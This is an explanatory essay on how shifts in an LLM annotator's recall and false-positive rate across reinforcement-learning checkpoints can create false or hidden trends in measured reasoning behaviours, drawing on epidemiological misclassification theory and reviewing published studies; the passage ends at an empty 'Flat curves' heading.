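# Annotation error that varies across training checkpoints and the false trends it can create

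## How behaviours are counted across training checkpoints

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and an update makes well-scored attempts more likely. Many research groups now use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and web search. Besides whether test scores rise, they usually want to know whether the model has begun to check its work, drop failing approaches or plan ahead. The models write far too much for people to read it all, so researchers often have a second language model label each output for these behaviours. They then plot how often each label appears as training proceeds.

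The second model, the annotator, makes mistakes, and these may become more or less common because training changes the text it labels. A plotted trend can therefore reflect changes in the behaviour, changes in the annotator's error rate, or both.

### Outcome rewards, checkpoints and traces

In the simplest set-up, the reward depends only on the final answer. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models on mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes eight attempts at each problem. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each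 failure about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failures.

This reward has no term for verification or planning. A behaviour tends to spread if attempts that contain it succeed more often, but so does anything else that successful attempts share, such as greater length or a favourite phrase. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) rewarded behaviours directly in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, adding 0.1 to the reward for each different behaviour in an attempt. Most studies that label behaviours, however, use the labels only to describe the model, not to train it.

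A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at training step t. Zeng and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every five steps. A trace is the full text a model produces on one task. When the model works on a mathematics problem without tools, the trace is one continuous piece of reasoning that ends in an answer.

When a model uses tools, its trace contains the tools' outputs as well as the model's own text. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, write such a trace as a sequence (q, l₀, f₀, l₁, f₁, …), where q is the question, l₀ the model's first response, f₀ the output of the code in that response, and so on. The model receives one reward at the end, and the training update skips the tool outputs because the model did not write them. Search agents produce similar traces, which *Beyond Correctness* (2025) divides into four kinds of tagged block: the model's reasoning, its search queries,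 the retrieved text and the final answer.

Jin and colleagues combined the model's outputs and the search results into one document, then asked a language model annotator whether the reasoning at any step showed each behaviour. If a retrieved web page described someone checking a figure, the annotator could mistakenly attribute that behaviour to the model being studied.

Tool calls also need no annotator, because a program can count them. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), for example, the average number of executable calls per attempt rose from below one to about one during training. Counts of actions may not agree with labels on text. In *WebCoder* (2026), a study of an agent that builds web pages, words about inspecting the page became more frequent over training without a matching rise in use of the inspection tool.

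### From traces to a curve

The usual procedure goes back to Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, and Zeng and colleagues adapted it into the form that others have since copied. It has four steps:

1. Fix a set of problems, so that a change in the traces cannot come from a change in the questions.
2. Sample one or more traces per problem from each checkpoint.
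3. Give each trace to the annotator, with a prompt that defines the behaviours.
4. Compute the share of traces that the annotator flags for each behaviour, and plot it against the training step.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to annotate traces from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. They gave it definitions of four behaviours and asked it to list those present, each with an example from the trace, or to return an empty list if there were none. They preferred this to counting words such as "wait" or "recheck", which they considered only weakly related to the behaviours. The prompt also includes an instruction to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which seems more likely to encourage false alarms than to prevent them. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

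Annotating behaviours is a narrower task than grading. In *ExpRL* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4 receives the model's full response and a detailed rubric, and returns a structured list of strategies and behaviours without having to solve the problem. A check in the response can be counted even if it is mistaken.

Drawing more traces reduces sampling error but does not correct labels that are wrong in a consistent direction. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) drew 16 responses to each question of the 2024 AIME, 480 in all. For a rate near 50%, 480 independent traces would give a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The actual standard error is probably larger, because responses to the same question tend to resemble each other.

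Studies also differ in what they count. Suppose a trace contains three checks and one change of approach:

- Gandhi and colleagues asked their annotator, GPT-4o-mini, for the number of distinct occurrences, so verification scores 3.
- Zeng and colleagues report whether a response contains the behaviour at all, so verification scores 1. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) likewise counts each behaviour once per response.
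- *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* reports each behaviour as a share of all behaviours found. If that share rests on occurrences, verification makes up three quarters of this trace.
- *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) splits the trace into steps and assigns each step exactly one type.

These measures can move in different directions. If 60 of 100 traces contain verification at each of two checkpoints, while the number containing backtracking rises from 20 to 60, the share of traces with verification stays at 60%. But verification's share of all behaviours found, counting each once per trace, falls from 75% to 50%. The rest of the discussion uses the share of traces because it is the most common measure and the easiest to analyse. The true rate, θ, is the share of traces at a checkpoint that actually contain the behaviour. The flagged rate, p, is the share that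 the annotator labels as containing it.

### The four behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues studied Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. One of their puzzles gives the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32. The examples below are invented lines from an attempt at this puzzle.

| Behaviour | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result against a known condition | "(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is 8 × 4, which is 32, as required." |
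| Backtracking | Giving up an approach that has failed and switching to another | "30 + 4 − 3 leaves the 25 unused. Drop that and try multiplying." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into smaller steps | "First get a small number out of 25 and 30, then bring in the others." |
| Enumeration | Working through the possible cases | "If 4 comes last, the rest must make 28, 36, 8 or 128. Take each in turn." |

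The original list included backward chaining, which is reasoning from the goal to the inputs. Zeng and colleagues considered it irrelevant to their task and replaced it with enumeration. The enumeration example above arguably contains some backward chaining too, which shows how easily the categories overlap. *Apriel-Reasoner* handles one such overlap with an explicit rule that counts the check that reveals a failure as verification and the change of course that follows as backtracking.

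It is harder to distinguish a behaviour from ordinary work. Zeng and colleagues present one trace as an example of implicit verification because the model calculates a dot product and two vector lengths before it finds an angle. Another reader could call the same lines plain calculation. Gandhi and colleagues describe a related change in Qwen-2.5-3B. Earlier in training, the model wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one solution after another until it reached the target, without writing any evaluation. Whether that still counts as verification depends on the definition, which researchers need to settle before they can measure how often the annotator is wrong.

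### True labels and annotated labels

Measuring the annotator's errors requires a second set of labels for comparison, normally produced by people who follow written guidelines. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, call these gold labels and warn that even careful ones can contain errors. We assume for now that they are correct.

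Take 100 traces from one checkpoint, of which 40 really contain verification.

| | Annotator flags it | Annotator does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification present | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Verification absent | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The first two rows describe how the annotator treats each kind of trace:

- Recall, r, also called sensitivity, is the share of traces with the behaviour that the annotator flags: 30 out of 40, or 75%.
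- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of traces without the behaviour that the annotator flags: 6 out of 60, or 10%.
- Specificity is the share of traces without the behaviour that the annotator correctly leaves alone: 54 out of 60, or 90%. It always equals one minus the false-positive rate.

Precision is the share of flagged traces that really contain the behaviour. In the first column, that is 30 out of 36, or 83%.

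The true rate is 40% and the flagged rate is 36%, but the annotator got 16 of the 100 traces wrong. It missed the behaviour in ten traces and wrongly flagged it in six. These errors partly cancel, so a flagged rate close to the true rate is weak evidence that the annotator is accurate.

An annotator's precision can change between checkpoints even when its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Suppose that only 20 of 100 traces at an earlier checkpoint contained verification. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the annotator would flag 15 of those 20 traces and 8 of the other 80, so its precision would be 15 out of 23, or 65%. The rise from 65% to 83% comes entirely from verification becoming more common. A change in precision therefore does not by itself show that the annotator has become better or worse at its task, so comparisons across checkpoints should use recall and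 the false-positive rate.

### Differential and non-differential misclassification

The terms for that comparison come from epidemiology. In a study of whether statins, a class of cholesterol drug, affect the risk of dementia, researchers might ask participants what dose they took. People with dementia are less likely to remember, so their recorded doses would contain more errors than those of people without it. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. If both groups forgot equally often and in the same way, the misclassification would be non-differential.

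Non-differential error in a yes-or-no variable tends to bias an association towards zero, though chance can move the result of any single study the other way. Differential error can exaggerate an association, hide it or reverse it.

In behaviour tracking, the groups are checkpoints and the variable that may be wrong is the annotator's label. Misclassification is non-differential when recall and the false-positive rate are the same at every checkpoint, even if both are poor, and differential when either changes across checkpoints.

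### Has the behaviour moved, or has the error?

The silent checks that Gandhi and colleagues noticed show how this could happen. Suppose a researcher's definition includes them, and the annotator catches 90% of checks written out in words but only 30% of silent ones. At an early checkpoint, 40 of 100 traces contain verification, 30 with written checks and 10 with silent ones. The annotator catches 27 of the written checks and 3 of the silent ones, which gives the 30 correct flags in the table above. Later the true rate is still 40%, but 10 traces have written checks and 30 have silent ones. The annotator now catches 9 of each. With the same six false alarms, the flagged rate drops from 36% to 24%, and the plot shows a decline in verification that did not happen.

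These numbers are invented for illustration. Recall depends on both the annotator and the text, so it can change even when the annotator doesn't. The false-positive rate can change too. When one wrongly labelled passage is enough to flag a whole trace, a longer trace has more chances to be flagged by mistake. In one of the runs by Zeng and colleagues, the average response grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200.

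Replacing the annotator creates a different problem. Fang and colleagues point out that companies may change the models behind their online services without notice, so the same prompt can return different labels some months later. Labelling early checkpoints with one version and late checkpoints with another changes the measuring instrument partway through. A fairly simple remedy is to keep all the traces and relabel them with one fixed version. This does not remove a systematic error that Fang and colleagues list separately, in which a model performs worse on particular linguistic styles.

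A fixed prompt has the same limitation. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) used the same GPT-4o prompt to annotate a model's ordinary outputs and its outputs under an intervention. A change of instructions therefore can't explain a difference between the two sets, but the annotator may still miss more cases in one set than in the other. Running it again would not reveal this, because a consistent annotator would repeat its mistakes. To detect such a difference in error across checkpoints, researchers need trusted labels on traces from more than one checkpoint.

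## How a change in annotator error becomes a trend

The flagged rate at a checkpoint depends on the true rate, the annotator's recall and its false-positive rate. One equation relates these quantities, so we can calculate how far a change in the annotator's errors would move the plotted curve.

### The equation for the flagged rate

Traces with the behaviour make up a share θ of the total, and the annotator flags a fraction r of them. Traces without it make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the annotator flags a fraction f of those. Adding the two groups gives the flagged rate:

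p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

In the earlier table, the true rate was 40%, recall 75% and the false-positive rate 10%. The equation gives 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.36, which matches the 36 flagged traces. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for medical tests. Solving the equation for the true rate is the basis of a common correction.

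Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line, p = f + Jθ, where J is recall minus the false-positive rate (Youden's J). The line starts at f, when no trace contains the behaviour, and ends at r, when every trace does. A perfect annotator has a J of 1, so the flagged rate equals the true rate. If J is 0, the annotator flags traces with and without the behaviour equally often, so the flagged rate stays the same whatever the true rate is. If J is negative, the flagged rate falls when the true rate rises.

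For an imperfect annotator with a positive J, the line is too flat. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a language model judge therefore overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. False positives and false negatives cancel at θ = f / (f + 1 − r), which is about 29% for the annotator in the table. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, found the same pattern with a text classifier that scored nearly 90% on F-measure, a combination of precision and recall. Its counts of positive texts were too high when those texts were scarce and too low when they were common.

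### When the error rates stay constant

If recall and the false-positive rate are the same at two checkpoints, the measured change is J times the true change:

p₁ − p₀ = J(θ₁ − θ₀)

J cannot exceed 1, so constant error with a positive J can shrink a trend but cannot reverse it. For the annotator in the table, J is 0.65, and a true rise from 20% to 40% appears as a rise from 23% to 36%. The measured curve is a compressed and shifted copy of the true one, so its peaks and plateaus occur at the right training steps. Sampling noise can still reverse a small change, particularly if J is low.

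Constant error distorts ratios as well. In the same example the true rate doubles, but the flagged rate grows by only 57%. False positives cause all of this distortion. Without them the flagged rate would be recall times the true rate, rθ, so it would also double, however low the recall.

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* uses simulations to show that even a small error rate can bias an estimate. When specificity was perfect and the test missed the same share of infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the estimated odds ratio was within about 3% of the true one. With specificity at 99%, the median estimated odds ratio was 8% to 38% too high, which understated the vaccine's effect in every scenario.

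Constant error is therefore a fairly mild problem for anyone who only wants to know whether a behaviour became more common. But assuming that error stays constant is a strong assumption here. Forman's analysis explicitly excludes "class drift", in which the texts that make up a category change over time, and reinforcement learning changes the texts at every update.

### Splitting a measured change into three parts

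Now let all three quantities differ between an earlier checkpoint, 0, and a later one, 1. The measured change is:

p₁ − p₀ = r₁θ₁ + f₁(1 − θ₁) − r₀θ₀ − f₀(1 − θ₀)

Suppose the annotator had kept its earlier error rates on the later traces. The later flagged rate would then have been r₀θ₁ + f₀(1 − θ₁). Adding and subtracting this quantity, then grouping the terms, gives:

p₁ − p₀ = J₀(θ₁ − θ₀) + θ₁(r₁ − r₀) + (1 − θ₁)(f₁ − f₀)

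- The behaviour term, J₀(θ₁ − θ₀), is the change the plot would have shown with constant error.
- The recall term, θ₁(r₁ − r₀), comes from the annotator catching a larger or smaller share of real cases. Only traces with the behaviour contribute, so its weight is the true rate.
- The false-positive term, (1 − θ₁)(f₁ − f₀), comes from a change in how often the annotator flags traces without the behaviour. Its weight is the share of such traces.

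Another exact split uses the later J and the earlier true rate: J₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + θ₀(r₁ − r₀) + (1 − θ₀)(f₁ − f₀). The two splits assign different amounts to each term when the behaviour and the errors both change. Demographers face the same choice when they divide a difference between two death rates into parts due to age structure and to mortality at each age.

A plot of flagged rates shows only the sum of the behaviour term and the two error terms. The plotted trend has the wrong direction when the combined error terms are opposite in sign to the behaviour term and larger in magnitude.

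### A false rise and a hidden rise

Suppose 10% of traces contain verification at both checkpoints. Between them, the annotator's recall rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and its false-positive rate from 0.02 to 0.08, perhaps because the model now uses words like "check" and "confirm" more often. The flagged rate rises from 7.8% to 16.2%, so a reader of the plot would conclude that verification had more than doubled. The recall term accounts for 3.0 percentage points of the increase and the false-positive term for 5.4. The behaviour term is zero because the true rate of verification did not change.

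In a second case, the true rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but recall falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the false-positive rate stays at 0.02. This could happen if the model checks its work more often but more tersely. The behaviour term adds 7.8 percentage points and the recall term removes 8.0, so the flagged rate falls slightly, from 9.8% to 9.6%. If recall had fallen to 0.3, the flagged rate would have dropped clearly, to 7.6%.

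| Per 1,000 traces | False rise, earlier | False rise, later | Hidden rise, earlier | Hidden rise, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the behaviour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 18 | 72 | 18 | 16 |
| All flagged | 78 | 162 | 98 | 96 |

The false rise would be hard to detect from the usual quality measures. The annotator labels 94% of traces correctly at the earlier checkpoint and 92% at the later one, and its J improves from 0.58 to 0.82. Fang and colleagues warn that annotation error can bias later analyses even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high, and this is one way it can happen. For measuring a trend, a consistently mediocre annotator can be safer than one that improves partway through.

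In the hidden-rise example, the size of each term depends on how the change is split. Using the later J and the earlier true rate gives a behaviour term of 3.8 points instead of 7.8, and a recall term of −4.0 instead of −8.0. The true rate rose by ten points either way, so neither behaviour term should be read as an estimate of the true change.

The direction of the distortion depends on which group has the higher sensitivity. In the vaccine simulations with perfect specificity, a sensitivity of 97.5% in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people made the median odds ratio 9% too high, so the vaccine looked less effective than it was. Swapping the two sensitivities made the odds ratio 4% too low.

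US statistics on maternal deaths provide a real example of a false rise. Between 2003 and 2017, states adopted a new death certificate with a checkbox for current or recent pregnancy. Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, estimated that the checkbox raised the measured rate by an average of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 live births. They modelled the rate from 1999 to 2017 twice, first as if no state had the checkbox and then as if every state had it throughout. Neither version showed a significant overall change, which suggests most of the reported increase came from the new form.

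Both error terms probably contributed to the increase. Earlier certificates had missed many pregnancies, as many as 40% to 70% in some studies. But a review of 147 maternal deaths in Texas found no evidence of a recent pregnancy in about half of those with obstetric codes. Rossen and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from false positives. Here the instrument changed, whereas an annotator may stay fixed while the traces change. The same equation applies in both cases because it depends only on the error rates, not on their causes.

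### Rare behaviours

False positives matter most for rare behaviours because of the weights in the decomposition. When the true rate is 2%, the false-positive rate has a weight of 0.98 and recall has a weight of 0.02, so a one-point change in the false-positive rate moves the flagged rate 49 times as far as a one-point change in recall. At a true rate of 10% the ratio is 9 to 1. At 50% the two have equal weight, and above 50% recall matters more.

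If a behaviour's true rate stays at 2% and the annotator's recall stays at 0.8, an increase in the false-positive rate from 1% to 3% raises the flagged rate from about 2.6% to 4.5%. Raising recall to 1 instead would add only 0.4 points. For a behaviour that never occurs, the plot shows the false-positive rate at each checkpoint.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which implies a true rate of only 2.4%. More than half of the positive results would then be false. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the specificity figure comes from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Researchers studying a rare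 behaviour would have the same difficulty if they checked their annotator on only a few dozen traces that lack the behaviour.

The maternal death figures show a similar effect within one dataset. Rossen and colleagues cite a companion analysis in which using the checkbox roughly tripled recorded maternal deaths overall, but increased them more than 14-fold among women aged 40 and over. Deaths from causes such as cancer and heart disease become more common with age, so there are more deaths that a wrongly ticked box can turn into recorded maternal deaths. Earlier certificates may also have missed more real cases in this age group.

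### Why precision is a poor guide

Researchers who want to check an annotator often read a sample of the traces it flagged. This is cheap, especially when the behaviour is rare, but it measures precision. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula, which in the notation used here is:

precision = rθ / (rθ + f(1 − θ))

Precision rose in the earlier example, although the error rates were constant, because the true rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. Precision can change much more for rare behaviours. If recall stays at 0.8 and the false-positive rate stays at 0.05, an annotator flags 16 real cases and 49 false ones per 1,000 traces when the true rate is 2%, so precision is about 25%. When the true rate is 20%, it flags 160 real cases and 40 false ones, so precision is 80%.

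Differential error can be present even when precision is stable, just as a shift in precision does not prove it. Suppose the true rate stays at 20% while recall doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and the false-positive rate doubles from 0.025 to 0.05. Precision is 80% at both checkpoints, yet the flagged rate doubles from 10% to 20%. A check of only the flagged traces would find the same precision both times and miss that the trend is completely false. Detecting this requires reading unflagged traces too.

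### Two ways recall can change

A fixed annotator's recall can change with the form of the text. For example, it may catch a check in short, plain English but miss the same check in a long trace that mixes two languages. The check is just as clear to a careful human reader in both cases, but the annotator is worse at recognising it in the second. Fang and colleagues describe this kind of weakness on particular linguistic styles.

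The case mix may also change. Some instances of a behaviour are easy to recognise and others hard, and training can alter their proportions while the annotator responds to each kind exactly as before. If r(k) is the recall on cases of kind k, and wₜ(k) is the share of that kind among the traces with the behaviour at checkpoint t, then overall recall is a weighted average:

rₜ = Σₖ wₜ(k) r(k)

The earlier example of written and silent checks followed this formula. With three written checks for every silent one, recall was 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. When the proportions were reversed, recall fell to 0.45. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the error of a fixed judge in a robot experiment as the same kind of average.

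In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) examine when such an average can be expected to stay stable. They distinguish two ways a text may get its true label. In the first, the label shapes the text, as when a customer writes a product review to express an opinion they already have. If customers keep expressing the same opinions in the same ways, a fixed classifier's recall stays the same even when the share of positive reviews changes. In the second, the text determines the label, as when other people judge whether a finished review is helpful by features such as its length. If reviews in general become longer, the helpful ones probably do too, and a classifier for helpfulness may catch a different share of them.

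Behaviour labels seem closer to the helpfulness example, since a human labeller applies a definition to a finished trace. Even if we think of the model as first "deciding" to verify and then writing the check, training can change how it writes checks. Either way, there is little reason to expect recall to stay constant across checkpoints.

Medical researchers call the case-mix problem spectrum bias or the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) trace the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in a 1978 paper that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice. For instance, a pregnancy test would seem to work better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where more of the pregnant women are in the first weeks.

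Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with simulations in which each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood sugar, and has the disease if that value is above a cut-off. The test measures the trait with some error, so it is most often wrong about people near the cut-off. With 20% of people ill, sensitivity was 85% when the trait followed a single bell curve and 98% when the healthy and the ill formed two well-separated groups, because fewer ill people were near the cut-off.

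Traces have borderline cases too, such as lines that one reader calls verification and another calls plain calculation. If training replaces many of these lines with paragraphs headed "Checking the answer", the annotator's recall can rise even though the share of traces with verification stays the same.

Annotator error may also change when the behaviour itself becomes more common. When Usher-Smith and colleagues raised the average value of the trait in their simulations, more people were ill, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. If a behaviour followed this pattern, the recall and false-positive terms would both add to a genuine rise. The plotted trend would then be steeper than constant error predicts, and in some cases steeper than the true trend, so it is unsafe to assume that annotation error always makes a reported trend too shallow.

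The false-positive rate is also an average, taken over the traces without the behaviour. Usher-Smith and colleagues mention a blood marker for heart failure that can also be high in people with kidney failure, so its false-positive rate depends on how many of the people tested have kidney failure. Similarly, a trace in which the model writes "let me double-check" and then only repeats its answer can be mistaken for one with the behaviour. If training makes this habit more common, the false-positive rate rises even though the annotator treats any given trace the same way as before.

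Whether a change counts as one of form or of case mix depends on how finely the kinds of case are defined. If every distinct text counted as its own kind, any change in a consistent annotator's recall would be a change in mix. The distinction is still useful in practice, because if only the mix has changed, researchers can measure recall on each kind of case once and combine the results for each checkpoint according to its mix. If the annotator is responding to form, recall measured on early written checks may be wrong for later ones, so the later checks need new labels.

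### Longer traces and false positives

Longer traces have a higher false-positive rate because they give the annotator more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an annotator checks a trace in segments, has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each segment that doesn't contain the behaviour, and marks the whole trace if any segment is flagged. If the mistakes are independent, a trace with n segments and no real case is correctly left unmarked with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the false-positive rate per trace is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

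| Segments in the trace | False-positive rate per trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |

Zeng and colleagues saw traces grow from about 300 to 1,200 tokens in one run. With 60-token segments, that growth would increase the number of segments per trace from 5 to 20 and the false-positive rate per trace from 5% to 18%.

Recall per trace also rises as traces get longer, because a trace whose real case the annotator missed still counts as correctly flagged if the annotator wrongly flags another segment. Suppose 10% of traces contain one real case, which the annotator catches 80% of the time. As traces grow from 20 to 100 segments, recall per trace rises from about 83% to 93% and the share of traces flagged rises from 25% to 66%, while the true rate stays at 10%.

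Breast cancer screening offers a check on this calculation, since women have repeated tests and each can give a false alarm. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) analysed almost three million examinations in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*. They found a false-positive rate of 8.2% for a single annual digital mammogram and estimated that 56.3% of women would have at least one false alarm in ten years of annual screening, compared with 57.5% if the errors were independent. For a newer three-dimensional method, the rate per examination was 6.8% and the ten-year estimate was 49.6%, compared with 50.6% under independence. The ten-year figures come from a statistical model, since the women had only 3.3 examinations each on average, but repeated testing clearly makes at least one false alarm much more likely.

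Segments of one trace may be less independent than yearly mammograms. If a model has a habitual phrase that misleads the annotator, false alarms will cluster in the traces that contain it. With a 1% false-alarm rate per segment, the share of 20-segment traces with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 1%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 20%, if they never do. Most annotators also read the whole trace in one pass, and they may become stricter or less attentive as it gets longer. The calculation shows how large the effect of length could be, but measuring it for a particular annotator requires labelled traces of different lengths.

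Longer traces may also contain more of the behaviour. If each segment has a 1% chance of containing a real check, the same formula gives a true rate of 18% for traces of 20 segments and 63% for traces of 100. A perfect annotator would also find this rise, so it would not be an annotation error. Readers would still have to interpret whether the model had become more inclined to check its work or was writing more while checking at the same rate per segment.

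Someone has to read the flagged passages to tell real checks from false alarms. Dividing the number of flags by the length of the trace does not separate them, because both would give a flat line at one flag per 100 segments.

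## Published behaviour trends and how their annotators were checked

Four studies labelled behaviours repeatedly during reinforcement learning. Together they report large rises, one large fall and several flat trends. For each result, we need to know which combinations of true rate, recall and false-positive rate could have produced it, and whether the researchers' checks on their annotator rule any of them out.

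### Rising curves

Zeng and colleagues report the largest rise. GPT-4o found verification and backtracking in almost none of Mistral-Small-24B's responses to OlympiadBench problems before training, and in about half by the end. In one printed example, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, sees that it fails and writes "let's try another possibility". The model before this training does not attempt a check.

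Annotator error probably can't explain the whole rise. If the true rate had stayed near zero, the false-positive rate would have had to climb to about 50%. If the true rate had been near 50% throughout, GPT-4o would have had to miss nearly every case at the start. The true rate at the end is much less certain. A flagged rate of 50% implies a true rate of 37.5% if recall is perfect and the false-positive rate is 20%, but 62.5% if recall is 80% and there are no false positives. Zeng and colleagues measured neither error rate.

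Verification and enumeration also rose three- to fourfold in DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, from low starting levels. Zeng and colleagues note that these increases closely follow the growth in response length, and suggest that the models' reasoning had changed. Longer responses could also have produced the increases by adding false positives. In the earlier calculation, which used the growth in DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses, length alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 18%, also a three- to fourfold increase. Because that calculation assumed an error rate, it does not show that the reported rise is false, only that a rise of this size needs more checking than one from zero to a half.

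Some of the base models' responses also contained very little that an annotator could mistake for a behaviour. When asked for the angle between two lines, the base version of DeepSeek-Math-7B replied that it was not sure what the question meant. After training, it wrote a full solution. The annotation prompt requires GPT-4o to quote an example of every behaviour it lists, and a full solution has many more lines to quote. The false-positive rate could therefore rise during training even if GPT-4o judged each line by the same standard.

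The prompt encourages GPT-4o to find beneficial behaviours. Because the prompt was the same at every checkpoint, this encouragement cannot create a trend on its own, but it can if later traces contain more passages that a lenient reader would accept. The prompt also offers sample phrases, such as "Let's verify this result by...". If training teaches a model to write in this textbook style, GPT-4o may recognise a larger share of the model's checks.

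In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and a nearly identical prompt to compare ordinary GRPO with a method called DSRL on AIME 2025 problems. DSRL starts with a short phase that only makes incorrect responses less likely, leaving the question out of the update, and then switches to GRPO. All four behaviours increased faster under DSRL and reached higher levels. But its responses also grew longer, so GPT-4o may have had more text in which to find behaviours, real or not. Differential error can therefore distort comparisons between two methods at the same training step, as well as between two checkpoints of one run. DSRL also scored higher on most of the mathematics tests, which is consistent with more useful checking but doesn't measure it.

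### Keyword counts as a second measure

Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for DeepSeek-Math-7B with a count of seven expressions: "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The keyword measure stayed low and almost flat during training, while the measure based on GPT-4o's labels rose clearly. To understand the difference, they read responses that GPT-4o had flagged, found that many of the behaviours did not involve the keywords, and concluded that keyword counts were inadequate.

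The printed examples give mixed support to this conclusion:

- In a problem about averages, the trained model checks whether its numbers meet a stated condition and finds that they do not. This is clearly verification. However, Zeng and colleagues present it as a case without keywords, and the response contains "Let's try again", which includes one of the seven expressions.
- In a problem about prime numbers, the model writes "Let's check" before testing each of two numbers. The keyword list has "recheck" but not "check", so it misses this wording. But the task is to find out how many numbers in a sequence are prime, so testing them is arguably part of solving the problem.
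- The "implicit verification" example mentioned earlier is the trained model's solution to the angle problem. Zeng and colleagues describe its steps as recalculation, but the model calculates each quantity only once. Under a definition that requires checking a result, this would be a false positive.

At least three things could explain the gap between the two measures. DeepSeek-Math-7B may have verified more often using words outside the list. GPT-4o may have produced more false positives as the solutions became longer and more complete. Or DeepSeek-Math-7B may have checked its work about as often as before but stated the checks more clearly, which would raise GPT-4o's recall.

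The manual review could have helped separate the first two explanations if Zeng and colleagues had reported how many flagged responses they read at each checkpoint and how many labels they accepted. It could not test the third explanation, because that requires reading unflagged responses. The flat keyword count does not show which explanation is correct either, because a search for seven expressions will miss many real checks.

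In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, keyword frequencies and GPT-4.1-mini's labels agree. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to give shorter answers. As the responses shortened, the same seven expressions became less frequent per token, and backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10% of the behaviours that GPT-4.1-mini listed. The researchers consider the two results consistent because several of the expressions suggest backtracking. But if GPT-4.1-mini relies on words like "wait" to recognise backtracking, the two measures would agree even when those words did not accompany a change of approach.

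The reward favoured short correct answers, so some of the decline in backtracking was probably real. The size of the decline is hard to interpret because the measure is backtracking's share of all labels. The researchers chose this measure because behaviours like backtracking appeared in every response at the start, so the percentage of responses with backtracking would have begun at 100%. The total number of labels includes those in categories that GPT-4.1-mini made up, such as "Abstraction to Modular Arithmetic and Divisibility". If it added more of these categories at later checkpoints, backtracking's share would fall even if its frequency did not.

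Verification's share of the labels stayed about the same during training. In one printed example, however, the original model finishes a distance calculation by rechecking all its steps, while a model trained with a closely related method does not. If such omissions were common, the number of checks per response fell even though verification's share did not.

Tan and colleagues also counted "reflection" steps using word rules, separately from their GPT-4o labels. The rules classify a step as reflection if it begins with "Wait" or contains phrases such as "verify" or "make sure". After 20 training steps in the first phase of DSRL, they counted 6.54 times as many reflection steps as in the untrained model. This shows a large change in vocabulary, but "make sure" can introduce either a real check or a routine instruction.

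### Flat curves

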